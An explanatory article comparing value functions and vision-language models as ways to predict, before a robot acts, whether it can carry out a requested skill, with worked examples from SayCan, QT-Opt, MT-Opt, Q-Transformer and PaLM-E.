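# Predicting whether a robot can carry out a skill before it tries: vision-language models and value functions compared

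## What a feasibility check asks

Feasibility prediction in robotics means estimating, before a robot moves, whether it can carry out a requested action in the scene in front of it. Two kinds of learned model can make this estimate. A value function predicts the future reward a robot will collect from its present situation. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, so an engineer can give it the camera image and ask whether the action is possible.

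A kitchen robot, an arm on a wheeled base with a camera, is asked to "pick up the sponge". Usually the sponge is on the counter and the robot picks it up. But someone may have thrown the sponge away or left it on a shelf the arm can't reach, the gripper may already be holding it, or it may have soaked up so much water that the arm can't lift it. The request is the same in every case, and a photograph of the waterlogged sponge may look just like one of a dry sponge.

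A skill is a short behaviour that a robot has learned and that a person or a program can request by name, such as "pick up the sponge". Each skill has a policy, a learned function that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The scene is everything the outcome depends on at the time of the request, including the robot's posture and whatever its gripper holds.

People rarely name the skills they want a robot to use. They say "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and a planner, often a language model, has to turn that into a series of skills. The feasibility check comes after the planner proposes a skill and before the robot moves. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents a system called SayCan, in which a language model scores every available skill for its usefulness to the request and a value function scores it for its chance of success. The robot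 runs the skill with the highest product of the two scores, observes the changed scene and repeats the scoring until "done" scores highest.

SayCan's check ranks the candidates, while other checks reject infeasible ones outright. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, has a software layer between the language model and the robot that rejects a navigation command when it can't find a workable position for the robot's base. In one test, the robot had to fetch a teddy bear and had located three, two of which were out of reach because of obstacles or a high shelf. The layer sent the rejection back to the language model, which then tried another bear, and every trial ended at a feasible position.

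Current robot policies move even when they cannot do what they have been told. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy built on a vision-language model, outputs robot movements for any input. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six such policies in a simulated kitchen with ten tasks. All six moved the robot in every episode when the instruction was empty. When two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model received instructions that named real objects but impossible actions, in 61 to 73% of episodes the robot completed a different task that nobody had requested. This happens because the training data pairs every instruction with a demonstrated movement and has no examples of the robot holding still. After the researchers added such examples, the retrained policy no longer completed tasks on empty or meaningless inputs, but it still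 started moving on infeasible ones.

### A probability that belongs to robot, policy and scene

Ahn and colleagues write the probability a feasibility check should estimate as p(c | s, ℓ), where s is the state of the scene, ℓ is the description of the skill, and c is the event that the skill succeeds when its policy starts from s. Feasibility therefore depends on the robot, the policy and the scene together. The probability changes if the robot is fitted with a longer arm, the policy is retrained or the sponge to be picked up is moved back ten centimetres. A motion that one arm can make may be impossible for another, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Physical AI*, and recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

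The formula for feasibility does not include the user's purpose. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) drops the user's instruction from its derivation because, once the starting state and the planned steps are fixed, the chance that a step succeeds no longer depends on it. After some further approximations, the formula reduces to the output of a Q-function, a value function that also takes the next action as input. Picking up the sponge is as feasible when the user has asked for coffee as when the user has spilled it, though it is more useful after the spill.

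Feasibility can also change quickly. Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, give the example of a self-driving car waiting to turn left across traffic. There was no gap a second ago, there is one now, and it will have closed in half a second. Conditions in a kitchen change more slowly, but a person can still take the sponge a robot needs while the robot is deciding.

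No one can directly observe the probability that a skill will succeed, because each trial yields only a success or a failure. A success proves that the task was possible in that configuration, but failure to find a solution does not prove it impossible. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) records its results with this difference in mind. If a policy succeeds seven times in ten from a given scene, researchers who label the scene from a single run will call it infeasible three times in ten. Any study that scores a feasibility check therefore has to establish the correct answer through repeated trials or human judgment.

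### Five questions about one sponge

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating five different questions as one.

Checking whether the sponge is in the kitchen is a perception task. If it is absent, the probability of picking it up is zero, but its presence leaves that probability almost entirely undetermined. A sponge that the camera does not show may be in a drawer, so the right response may be to look for it.

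Whether an action is physically possible depends on sizes, weights, distances and obstacles. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can judge how heavy an object is, whether a gripper can grasp it, whether an arm can reach it, and whether a block can be removed while another rests on it. Images show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, so even a good model can't reliably tell from a single photograph how heavy a waterlogged sponge is. PAC Bench also doesn't give the models access to a specific robot. A high score is therefore evidence that a model understands physical preconditions, but little evidence of how often a particular robot will succeed.

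Whether a competent robot could carry out a skill is a separate question from how likely this robot's policy is to succeed, and a feasibility check should estimate the second. A sponge may be dry, light and close, and the policy may still miss it because it was trained on yellow sponges and this one is grey on a grey counter. A value function learned from the robot's own attempts has at least been exposed to such failures. A vision-language model receives only an image and the name of a skill, so unless someone supplies a record of how often this policy fails, through training or in the prompt, it can only estimate whether a competent robot could do the task. Much of the comparison between the two estimators depends on how much the answers to these two questions differ.

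When the gripper already holds the sponge, the feasibility of picking it up depends on what counts as success. If success means that the sponge is in the gripper at the end, the robot succeeds by standing still, and the probability is close to one. If success means performing the pick-up motion, the robot can no longer succeed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that are already done among several kinds of instruction that a robot should decline, with the example of a robot told to turn off a monitor that is already off. The correct response in its benchmark is to withhold execution. An accurate value function with a reward for the final state would instead give the skill a high value, which favors going ahead.

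Whether an action is safe or permitted is also a separate question from whether the robot can do it. A sponge leaning against a lit burner may be easy to pick up but unsafe to touch. The survey *Visual Affordance and Function Understanding* (Hassanin, Khan and Tahtali, 2018) describes socially forbidden actions that any capable gripper could do, such as opening a handbag that someone has left on the next chair. Conversely, Bou Ammar (2026) points out in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that a policy can choose a move that is harmless in itself but leaves no way to complete the task safely. Yeke and colleagues study benign instructions that the robot cannot or should not execute as given, and they treat benchmarks of malicious or harmful commands as addressing a different problem.

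### Two meanings of "affordance"

Papers on this subject often call feasibility "affordance", a word with a longer history and a second meaning. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word, and his 1979 account, *The Theory of Affordances*, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". They have to be measured relative to that animal. For example, a human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the distance between the larger cube's opposite faces exceeds the hand's span. Similarly, a surface at knee height affords sitting, and that height is lower for a child than for an adult.

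*Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, 2020) traces how the meaning of "affordance" changed after Gibson. Donald Norman brought the term into design in 1988 and used it for both what an object offers and what it appears to offer. In 1991 William Gaver separated the two. He called an affordance false if an agent perceives it but it has no real function, as with a placebo button, and hidden if it exists but is not evident. Roboticists then redefined an affordance as a relation between an object, an action and an effect. Graves and colleagues came closer to the sense that matters here by modelling an affordance as a prediction of what will follow if an agent acts by a particular policy. Their definition depends on the policy, as Gibson's depended on the individual animal.

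In computer vision, however, "affordance" more often concerns location. Hassanin and colleagues define affordance detection as finding the relevant objects in an image and labelling them with the actions they allow. A related task assigns such a label to every pixel in a region. *AFUN* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a model that takes an image with depth information and a task, such as opening a drawer. The model marks the region to touch and predicts the curve along which the object will then move. This output is useful to a robot that has decided to act, but it doesn't include an estimate of whether that robot will succeed. The researchers consider the model's ability to work without tuning to a particular robot's body a strength.

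Some datasets used to train robot planners still treat feasibility as a yes-or-no question. *RoboBrain* (2025) has a category of "discriminative affordance" questions, with templates such as whether a task is "something that can be accomplished right now", and *RoboInter* (2026) has the same category. The labels may mix feasibility with usefulness, which SayCan scores separately. RoboInter describes its negative questions as testing whether a proposed task is not the correct next action, so the correct answer would be "no" for a robot that could pick up the sponge but should open the drawer first.

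### Before, during and after the attempt

A feasibility check comes before the policy starts. Failure detection comes later and has more evidence to use, because the attempt has left traces in the scene. The two are easy to confuse because the same model can do both. *RoboVQA* (Sermanet, Ding and colleagues, 2023) generated its training questions by cutting recordings of office tasks at different moments. A question placed before a step can be about whether the step is possible, and one placed after it can be about whether the step succeeded. *PaLM-E* (2023), a vision-language model for robots, is scored separately on the two tasks, and a good score on one does not show how well the model does on the other.

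*VADER* (2024) uses visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, both before and after a skill runs. Before wiping a table, for example, the robot checks whether the table is clear. Afterward, the model assesses the result. *VADER* classes both assessments as affordance, which can mislead readers.

Monitoring during execution falls between the two. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates from the current image whether an attempt is already failing, and also forecasts where the policy's next proposed actions will lead. The forecast looks ahead, as a feasibility check does, but the robot is already moving and may already have done some harm. Gao and colleagues observe that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which the original plan cannot continue. Of the three, only a check before the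 start can prevent the first bad movement.

### Counting the mistakes

A check that returns "yes" or "no" can give a false approval, which lets the robot attempt an infeasible skill and fail, or a false refusal, which stops it from attempting a feasible one. If a check makes enough mistakes, the robot can do worse than it would with no check. In the experiments of *Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (2023), a planner with no perception completed more tasks than two planners that asked a vision-language model about actions by name, because the model's wrong answers disrupted the plans. A version that asked about concrete conditions, such as whether the plate is clean, did better than all three.

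Suppose researchers put 100 requests to a robot, 60 of them feasible, and record what the check returns. The counts are invented.

| | Check returns "yes" | Check returns "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Skill is feasible (60) | 45 | 15 (false refusals) |
| Skill is infeasible (40) | 5 (false approvals) | 35 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, here 45 of 50, or 0.90. Recall is the share of feasible cases that get a "yes", here 45 of 60, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or 0.82.

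These figures can make a check look better than it is. A check that always returned "yes" would have a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.75, not far behind, even though it would never stop the robot. None of the three formulas counts the 35 correct refusals. Precision also depends on the mix of requests. If the same check received 20 feasible and 80 infeasible requests, with the same error rates, it would return 15 correct approvals and 10 false ones, so precision would fall to 0.60 while recall stayed at 0.75. For a robot working among people, the share of infeasible requests that the check approves (5 of 40 in the table, or 12.5%) is often more useful, but papers do not always include it.

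Most checks produce a score, and an engineer sets the threshold above which it counts as "yes". Raising the threshold generally reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. A check is well calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match observed success rates, so the robot should complete about 80% of the skills that score 0.8. A check can separate feasible skills from infeasible ones and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 0.3 to every skill that nearly always works and 0.1 to every skill that never does, a threshold of 0.2 separates them perfectly. But an engineer who multiplied the scores for a plan with three steps, each scoring 0.3, would get 0.027 and abandon a plan that was almost certain to succeed.

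## Value functions as estimates of feasibility

In reinforcement learning, a robot improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Whether a value function can estimate feasibility depends on how engineers define that reward. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. If its policy picks up a sponge seven times in ten from a given scene, the average reward from that scene is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is also the probability of success.

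The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward that arrives k steps later multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is a final 1 for success or 0 for failure, the sum is 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability that π succeeds from s. Ahn and colleagues built SayCan on this equality, which holds only for the policy being evaluated and only without discounting.

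The options framework (1999) already addressed when a skill may start. It gives each skill a policy, a rule for stopping and an "initiation set" of the states in which the skill may begin. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of this line of work, defines membership of the set as yes or no, but notes that practical systems often relax it to a degree between 0 and 1. Many systems assume that any skill can start anywhere. *LISPR* (2020) instead learned initiation sets by training predictors of success, which are essentially value functions. *Value Function Spaces* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2021) dropped initiation sets because the skills' value functions already contain the information. Its method describes a scene by listing the value of every skill in it, so for a robot with eight skills, a desk with two blocks and a drawer becomes eight numbers. SayCan adopted this list to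 represent what the robot can do.

### Learning the value from attempts

The simplest way to learn such a value is to record many attempts and train a network to predict each outcome from the first image. Graves and colleagues treat this as a special case of value prediction and compare it with temporal-difference learning, which is more common in reinforcement learning. Predicting final outcomes is unbiased, but the learner has to store whole attempts, its updates are noisy, and it can't easily learn about one policy from attempts made by another. Temporal-difference learning updates an estimate after every step, using the estimate for the next step in place of the final outcome. Its updates are less noisy and it can reuse other policies' attempts, but early in training it learns from inaccurate estimates.

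The usual version works with a Q-function, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. Suppose the action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

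Suppose a robot lifts a sponge successfully 90% of the time once its gripper has closed around it. With no discounting, the Q-function learns a value of 0.9 for lifting. One step earlier, closing the fingers captures the sponge 80% of the time and otherwise ends the attempt, so the targets for closing are 0.9 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.72. Training carries final outcomes backward in this way to the estimate for the opening image, which is the estimate a feasibility check needs.

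The maximum in the update has a consequence for feasibility. It makes the Q-function estimate what would happen if the robot always took its highest-scoring action, even when the recorded attempts came from a clumsier policy. To score a whole scene, an engineer takes the same maximum once more:

v(s) = max Q(s, a), over all actions a.

If a robot had only ten possible actions, finding the best one would mean comparing ten scores. But an arm can move in any direction by any amount, so a program has to search, and the systems described here use the cross-entropy method. In the version used for grasping in *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), the program draws 64 random actions, scores each with the Q-function and keeps the best six. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to those six and draws 64 new actions from it. After two such rounds it has a good action, and that action's score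 serves as v(s). The search suits grasping because scores can be high for movements toward either of two objects and low for a movement into the gap between them, a pattern that methods assuming a single peak can't handle.

### QT-Opt and MT-Opt

QT-Opt learned from about 580,000 real grasp attempts by seven robot arms, each standing over a bin of objects with a camera behind its shoulder. The system labelled each attempt automatically by comparing two pictures. The camera took the first after the arm had moved out of view, and the second after the gripper had opened over the bin. If the pictures differed, the gripper must have dropped an object, so the attempt earned a reward of 1. QT-Opt's network ended in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

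Robots trained on these recordings alone grasped unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts, and adding 28,000 attempts by the latest version of the policy to the training data raised this to 96%. Both figures measure the policy's performance. They are good evidence that the Q-function can pick the best action within a scene, but it could do that and still misjudge how likely that action is to work. Some labels were also wrong. Three of the best policy's 28 apparent failures were successful grasps that the picture comparison had missed. A value function trained this way estimates how often the labelling procedure will register a success, which is close to the true success rate only if the procedure is reliable.

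QT-Opt had one skill, lifting any object from the bin. *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to twelve tasks, such as lifting a carrot or placing an object on one section of a plate. A single Q-function received the image, the action and a code for the task. The rewards came from a success detector, a second network that took images from the end of an attempt and estimated, for each task, whether the robot had completed it. People labelled about 5,000 images per task to train the detector. The robots then recorded nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months.

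One attempt can be used to train such a network on several tasks. Lifting a carrot counts as a success for "lift carrot" and "lift any object", and as a failure for "lift banana". MT-Opt shared attempts among related tasks in this way and also balanced the training data so that rare tasks and rare successes appeared often enough. With both measures, the robots averaged 58% success over the twelve tasks, compared with 32% for a shared network with neither.

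Failed attempts proved to be important training data. A policy trained only to lift a toy sausage, on 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, succeeded in 3% of attempts. MT-Opt, which had the same successes but also used many failures from other tasks, often successful grasps of the wrong object, succeeded in 39%. MT-Opt also learned eleven more tasks, so the added failures may not explain the whole gap. Feasibility prediction needs failures too, because a network that has seen few failed attempts at a skill has little basis for giving that skill a low value.

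Balancing successes and failures in the training data makes the values less accurate as probabilities. If a skill succeeds once in ten tries from a given scene, but half of the training examples are successes, the network's estimate will rise toward one half. The robot still chooses sensible actions because the distortion affects good and bad actions alike.

### What discounting does to the score

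QT-Opt also discounted its rewards, as most reinforcement learning systems do. If an attempt succeeds after T steps, its discounted reward is γ^T. The value is the probability of success multiplied by the average of γ^T over the successful attempts, so it depends on both how likely the skill is to work and how long it takes.

The table gives three invented skills at a discount of 0.95.

| Skill | Success rate | Steps | Value |
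|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a sponge nearby | 90% | 10 | 0.54 |
| Fetch a sponge from the far end of the counter | 90% | 30 | 0.19 |
| Grab a slippery bottle nearby | 40% | 5 | 0.31 |

The two sponge skills are equally feasible, but one scores almost three times as high as the other. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the bottle skill, even though the robot drops the bottle more often than not, and reject the distant sponge, which it nearly always fetches. No single threshold can fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the distant sponge also accepts the bottle.

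The settings used on real robots can push a value well below the probability of success. QT-Opt used a discount of 0.9, which makes a certain success ten steps away worth 0.35. It also subtracted 0.05 for every step before the end, to make the robot grasp quickly, and this lowers the value to less than 0.1. *Q-Transformer* (2023) describes a later system that learns Q-functions from recordings of real robots, using the network architecture behind most language models. The paper says that its Q-values "may be interpreted as probabilities of task success". But the discount was 0.98 and the recorded attempts lasted 35 steps on average, so a skill that took that long and was certain to succeed would start with a value of about 0.49.

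Engineers choose these settings to get a good policy. In one set of QT-Opt experiments, lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the grasp rate from 53% to 28%. Adding the step penalty while keeping the discount at 0.9 raised the rate from 53% to 63%. Kalashnikov and colleagues also credit the 0.9 discount with helping keep the estimates from running too high. Setting the discount γ to 1 would make the values easier to interpret but could make them harder to learn.

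If a skill always takes about the same time, dividing its value by the discount over that time recovers the success probability, as 0.54 divided by 0.95^10 gives about 0.9. Where durations vary, an engineer needs to compare values with observed success rates for each skill or set a separate threshold for each one. Distance can also affect the values within a single skill. In *Q-Transformer*'s examples, the values stand out more sharply for objects close to the robot, which it can grasp faster and more easily. Part of that difference reflects feasibility and part reflects only time, since ten extra steps at a discount of 0.98 lower the value by 18% even if the grasp is just as reliable.

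### SayCan's scores

SayCan adapted MT-Opt's method by replacing the fixed code that identifies each skill with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the skill's description. One network can then score both "pick up the apple" and "pick up the can". The robot learned these values in simulation, where another network, RetinaGAN, made the simulated images look more like photographs while preserving the objects in them. Training took about 100 hours on specialised chips, with 3,000 processors running simulated attempts and another 3,000 computing the targets for the Q-function.

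According to Ichter and Hausman (2022) in *Towards Helpful Robots*, the team used behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded movements, to train the policies that moved the real arm. The recordings were 68,000 demonstrations by human operators and 12,000 successful attempts by earlier policies. Ahn and colleagues found that the cloned policies succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, so they used the cloned policies to control the arm and kept the reinforcement-learning network for its values.

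SayCan scores each skill ℓ by multiplying p(ℓ | i), the language model's probability that ℓ is the right next step for instruction i, by p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that ℓ succeeds from state s. This product is proportional to the chance of progress on the request, assuming that a successful skill advances the request with probability p(ℓ | i) and that a failed skill never advances it. The second assumption is a simplification, since a failed attempt can leave things worse.

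The raw values were not usable as probabilities, which Ahn and colleagues put down to artifacts of training and implementation. They observed that the value of a "pick" skill bottomed out at around 0.2 when the skill was impossible and reached about 0.5 when it succeeded, so they stretched that range by hand:

affordance = (v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), cut off at 0 and 1.

Rescaling maps raw values of 0.2 or less to 0, values of 0.5 or more to 1, and values in between linearly, so 0.35 becomes (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.5. The constants 0.2 and 0.5 came from the range of the raw values, without a test of whether the scores between 0 and 1 are well calibrated.

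The other skills had no learned value at all:

- "Put down" always scored 1.0, because the language model alone was enough to work out that placing comes after picking.
- "Go to" had a score based on the distance to the destination, on a scale from 0 to 100 metres. The printed formula leaves out the distance itself, evidently by mistake. If the intended score falls steadily with distance, a table five metres away gets 0.95, and no destination in a kitchen gets much less.
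- "Done", which ends the plan, scored 0.1.

A further rule stopped the robot from repeating a skill it had already completed, such as driving to a table it was standing next to. A value function alone would give a high score to picking up a sponge that was already in the gripper, and this rule prevents that repetition. The main experiments used learned feasibility scores only for picking things up, and simple rules for the rest.

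### Multiplying and thresholding

The 0.1 for "done" lets SayCan refuse a request. If every useful skill scores close to zero, "done" has the highest product and the robot stops. But nothing tells the user that the request was impossible, and the robot won't stop if another skill has a higher product. Suppose someone asks for a sponge that is out of reach. The scores below are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
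|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Pick up the can | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model gives the can a low score as an answer to the request, but the robot picks it up anyway, because the can is easy to pick up and the sponge now scores too low to be chosen. "Put down the sponge" would also have scored higher than "done", although the robot isn't holding a sponge.

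With a threshold, the program instead discards every skill whose affordance falls below, for example, 0.5, exempts "done" from the test, and chooses the remaining skill with the best language score. Here "done" wins with a language score of 0.05, and the robot stops. The program can also apply the threshold to the requested skill alone, which gives a yes or no and leaves the response to another part of the system. The PaLM-E paper later used a thresholded value function of this sort as the baseline for its own model.

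Multiplying by the value keeps information that a threshold discards. If two sponges are on the counter and picking them up scores 0.55 and 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 treats them as equally good, while a product favors the more reliable grasp. Products are also less sensitive to badly scaled values. If discounting halves the score of every skill, each product halves too and the ranking stays the same, whereas a fixed threshold would start to exclude skills that used to pass. SayCan is only partly protected, because its constants of 1.0 and 0.1 don't shrink with the "pick" values. A general fall in those values therefore makes the robot more likely to put things down or stop.

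SayCan multiplies a skill's language score by its rescaled value. The rescaling turns any "pick" value up to 0.2 into zero, so a pick skill at or below that threshold gets a combined score of zero, however high its language score. Above the threshold, a higher language score can make up for a lower value, and vice versa.

### The test on 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested the system in a mock office kitchen with 101 instructions, ranging from "let go of the coke can" to requests that take ten or more steps. A plan counted as correct if two of three people judging it agreed that it could achieve the instruction. With the affordance scores, 84% of plans were correct, compared with 67% when the robot ran whichever skill the language model scored highest. Ichter and Hausman describe this as halving the errors, from 33% to 16%. They also report that the scores raised correct plans from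 38% to 70% with FLAN, a smaller language model.

The gain varied a good deal between types of instruction.

| Type of instruction | Number | Correct with affordances | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% |
| Unusual nouns | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| Unusual verbs | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% |
| Dependent on the robot's state | 11 | 64% | 18% |
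| Crowd-sourced | 15 | 87% | 67% |
| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% |

The scores made no difference when the user spelled out the steps. They helped most on instructions whose correct plan depends on where the robot is and what it is holding. The robot received the command "put the coke can down on the far counter" from several starting points, such as beside the user with an empty gripper, or already at the far counter with the can in hand. A language model given only the command can't tell these situations apart. Seven of the eleven plans in this group were correct with the scores, compared with two without them.

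SayCan produced 85 correct plans with affordance scores and 68 without them, and five of the 17 extra correct plans are in that small group. The groups are too small for precise comparisons, though a rise from two to seven out of eleven is hard to attribute to chance alone. Removing the affordance scores also removed the hand-written ones for "go to", "put down" and "done", so the difference of 17 plans reflects all of SayCan's feasibility scores together, and the learned values' share is unknown.

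The team attributed 65% of the remaining planning errors to the language model and 35%, or about six of the 16 incorrect plans, to the affordances. The affordance estimates were most useful for state-dependent instructions, but they were also weakest there, since misjudged affordances caused most of the failures on those instructions.

The test gave a plan credit only if it could achieve the instruction, so it could not reward a correct refusal. The results are evidence that feasibility scores improve the choice among skills, but the test did not measure how often SayCan would have stopped when a person asked for something impossible. The example of the can suggests that it would often have done something else instead.

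### Values for one policy, actions from another

A value equals the probability of success only for the policy it describes. SayCan's values described a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the arm was moved by a policy cloned from human operators. Suppose the first policy tips a flat packet on its edge before gripping it, and the second always grips from above. The value function will then give a high score to a packet that the robot can't pick up. Scores can also be too low, since the cloned policies were better on average and must have succeeded in some situations where the other policy failed.

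Part of the mismatch arises because v(s) = max Q(s, a) scores the best first movement the search can find, while the cloned policy may choose another. Scoring the cloned policy's choice would remove that part, but the Q-function would still estimate value as if the reinforcement-learning policy took over from the second step.

SayCan also can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. After the robot runs a skill, the program adds it to the plan so far, whether or not it worked.

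The remedy is to learn a value function for the policy that will act. Shah and colleagues point out that this is possible for any skill, however the robot learned it, by running its policy and fitting a value function to the results. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies this approach to current vision-language-action models. It starts from recorded attempts by a fixed policy, each marked as a success or a failure, and trains a separate network to predict the outcome at every step. The network's input can include the current image, past actions and the policy's internal state, and its output lies between 0 and 1. Earlier work trained such predictors on final outcomes alone. The new method adds the temporal-difference update to make the predictions match observed success rates. The paper discusses using these predictions to detect failures while the robot moves,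 but a prediction made before the first movement is a feasibility estimate for that policy.

### Simulation and real kitchens

SayCan learned its values from simulated attempts, and a simulator omits some of the conditions a real robot meets. RetinaGAN made the simulated images more realistic, but it did not change how simulated objects slid or bent, or how much they weighed. If every simulated sponge is dry, for example, the training data contain no failures with wet ones.

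*Q-Transformer* directly measured how well Q-values identify feasible tasks in a set of real robot recordings. It compared SayCan's values, which were trained in simulation, with values learned from real attempts. Some of the real-data training also used relabelling, which paired a recorded attempt with the name of a different, randomly chosen task and set the reward to 0, so that the network learned to tell tasks apart.

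| Source of the values | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, as in SayCan | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Real attempts | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Real attempts with relabelling | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Of the tasks that SayCan's value functions rated feasible, 39% were not, and the functions rated 32% of the feasible tasks infeasible. Training on real data alone removed most of the false negatives but none of the false positives, which fell only when relabelling added examples of failure. Those examples therefore contributed at least as much to *Q-Transformer*'s better score as the move from simulated to real data. This is consistent with *MT-Opt*'s finding about lifting sausages. *Q-Transformer* also used a different network and trained it on the same kind of recordings used in the test, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of simulation.

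Relabelling can also teach the network to undervalue feasible tasks. It counts an episode in which the robot picks up a can as a failure to pick up the apple, though the apple may have been easy to reach. Recall did fall from 0.93 to 0.89.

The same paper reports a test with SayCan-style requests. When Q-Transformer supplied both the values and the movements, 93% of plans were correct and the robot carried out 93% of the requests. With SayCan's values and a policy trained by imitation, the figures were 87% and 67%. Planning improved by six percentage points and execution by 26, so most of the benefit probably came from a better policy.

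### Overestimation on unfamiliar scenes

The maximum of several uncertain estimates is too high on average. If two actions each have a true success rate of 0.5 and the network estimates 0.3 and 0.7, the average estimate is correct but the maximum is 0.7. Searching over more than a hundred candidate actions makes a large overestimate more likely, and training then carries it back to the values of earlier steps. A feasibility check that relies on these inflated values can approve skills the robot is likely to fail.

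*QT-Opt* reduced overestimation by keeping two delayed copies of the network and using the lower of their two estimates as the training target. In real grasping, this succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 63% for a milder correction. A network trained on recordings never learns the outcome of actions that nobody tried, and it tends to score them too high. *Q-Transformer* went further and pushed the value of every untried action toward 0 during training, and performance collapsed without this step.

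Both corrections apply to states in the training data. They lower the network's value estimates for an odd movement in a familiar kitchen, but they include nothing to lower its estimates in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the value of every movement is an extrapolation. Further attempts help. QT-Opt suggests that the 28,000 additional grasps worked so well because the robot acted on overoptimistic estimates and failed, which exposed the errors. A feasibility check is meant to prevent those failures, so in a new setting it lacks the evidence that would correct it.

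### Skills without a value function

Many skills have no value function, because scripted motions and imitation-learned policies can run without one. Fitting one afterward requires recorded attempts, including failures, and until someone collects them, engineers use rules instead. For example, the public version of SayCan moves coloured blocks with an imitation-learned policy and uses an object detector as its affordance function, so it checks whether a block is present but not whether the arm can move it.

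Ahn and colleagues added opening, closing and filling drawers to SayCan with a simple score that counted every drawer skill as possible if the robot was next to the drawer. Over 21 requests, all the plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them. In most failures, the robot failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it fully, and a score based only on the robot's position cannot predict either problem.

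## Asking a vision-language model whether a skill is possible

A vision-language model can judge whether a skill is possible even if the skill has no value function, because the model needs only an image and the skill's name. The check is a form of visual question answering in which a program sends the model the robot's camera image with a question such as "Is it possible to pick up the sponge here?" and reads the reply. *PaLM-E* asked the question this way in 2023, for a kitchen robot that worked much like SayCan's.

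### From camera image to answer

PaLM-E consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, PaLM. One version has 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with four billion in the encoder and eight billion in PaLM. The largest version has 562 billion.

The encoder is a Vision Transformer, which divides the image into a grid of small squares and produces vectors, or lists of numbers, that describe the parts of the image in the context of the whole. Its developers had trained it to classify images, so it could distinguish many kinds of object before it received any robot data.

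A language model also works with vectors. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. PaLM has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Image vectors can differ in length from these text vectors, so the projector converts each image vector v into a vector x that the language model can process:

x = Wv + b,

where training sets the matrix W and the offset b.

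The program then builds a single sequence from the word "Given", the converted image vectors and the question, with the name of the skill filled in. From here on, the language model handles image and text vectors in the same way. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the calculation repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it.

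Nothing in this process simulates the arm's movements or consults a record of earlier attempts.

### What PaLM-E learned from

Each training example pairs an image and a question with a correct answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. The PaLM-E paper describes training all three parts, and also training only the encoder and projector while the language model is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change. With a frozen language model, anything new the system learns, including what the robot can do, has to be encoded in the image vectors.

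Freezing the language model preserves what it has learned from text. When the developers trained every part of the 12-billion-parameter version, its performance on text-generation tests fell by 87%, while the largest version lost about 4%. On the kitchen robot's questions, training the language model instead of freezing it gave slightly better answers about feasibility, but the F1 score for recognising whether a skill had succeeded fell from 0.91 to 0.77.

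Most of the full training mixture had nothing to do with robots.

| Source of training examples | Share |
|---|---|
| WebLI, a collection of web images with text | 52.4% |
| Other captions, questions about images, and text | 38.7% |
| A robot pushing blocks on a table | 4.2% |
| The mobile manipulator in the kitchen | 3.1% |
| A simulated robot grasping and stacking objects | 1.6% |

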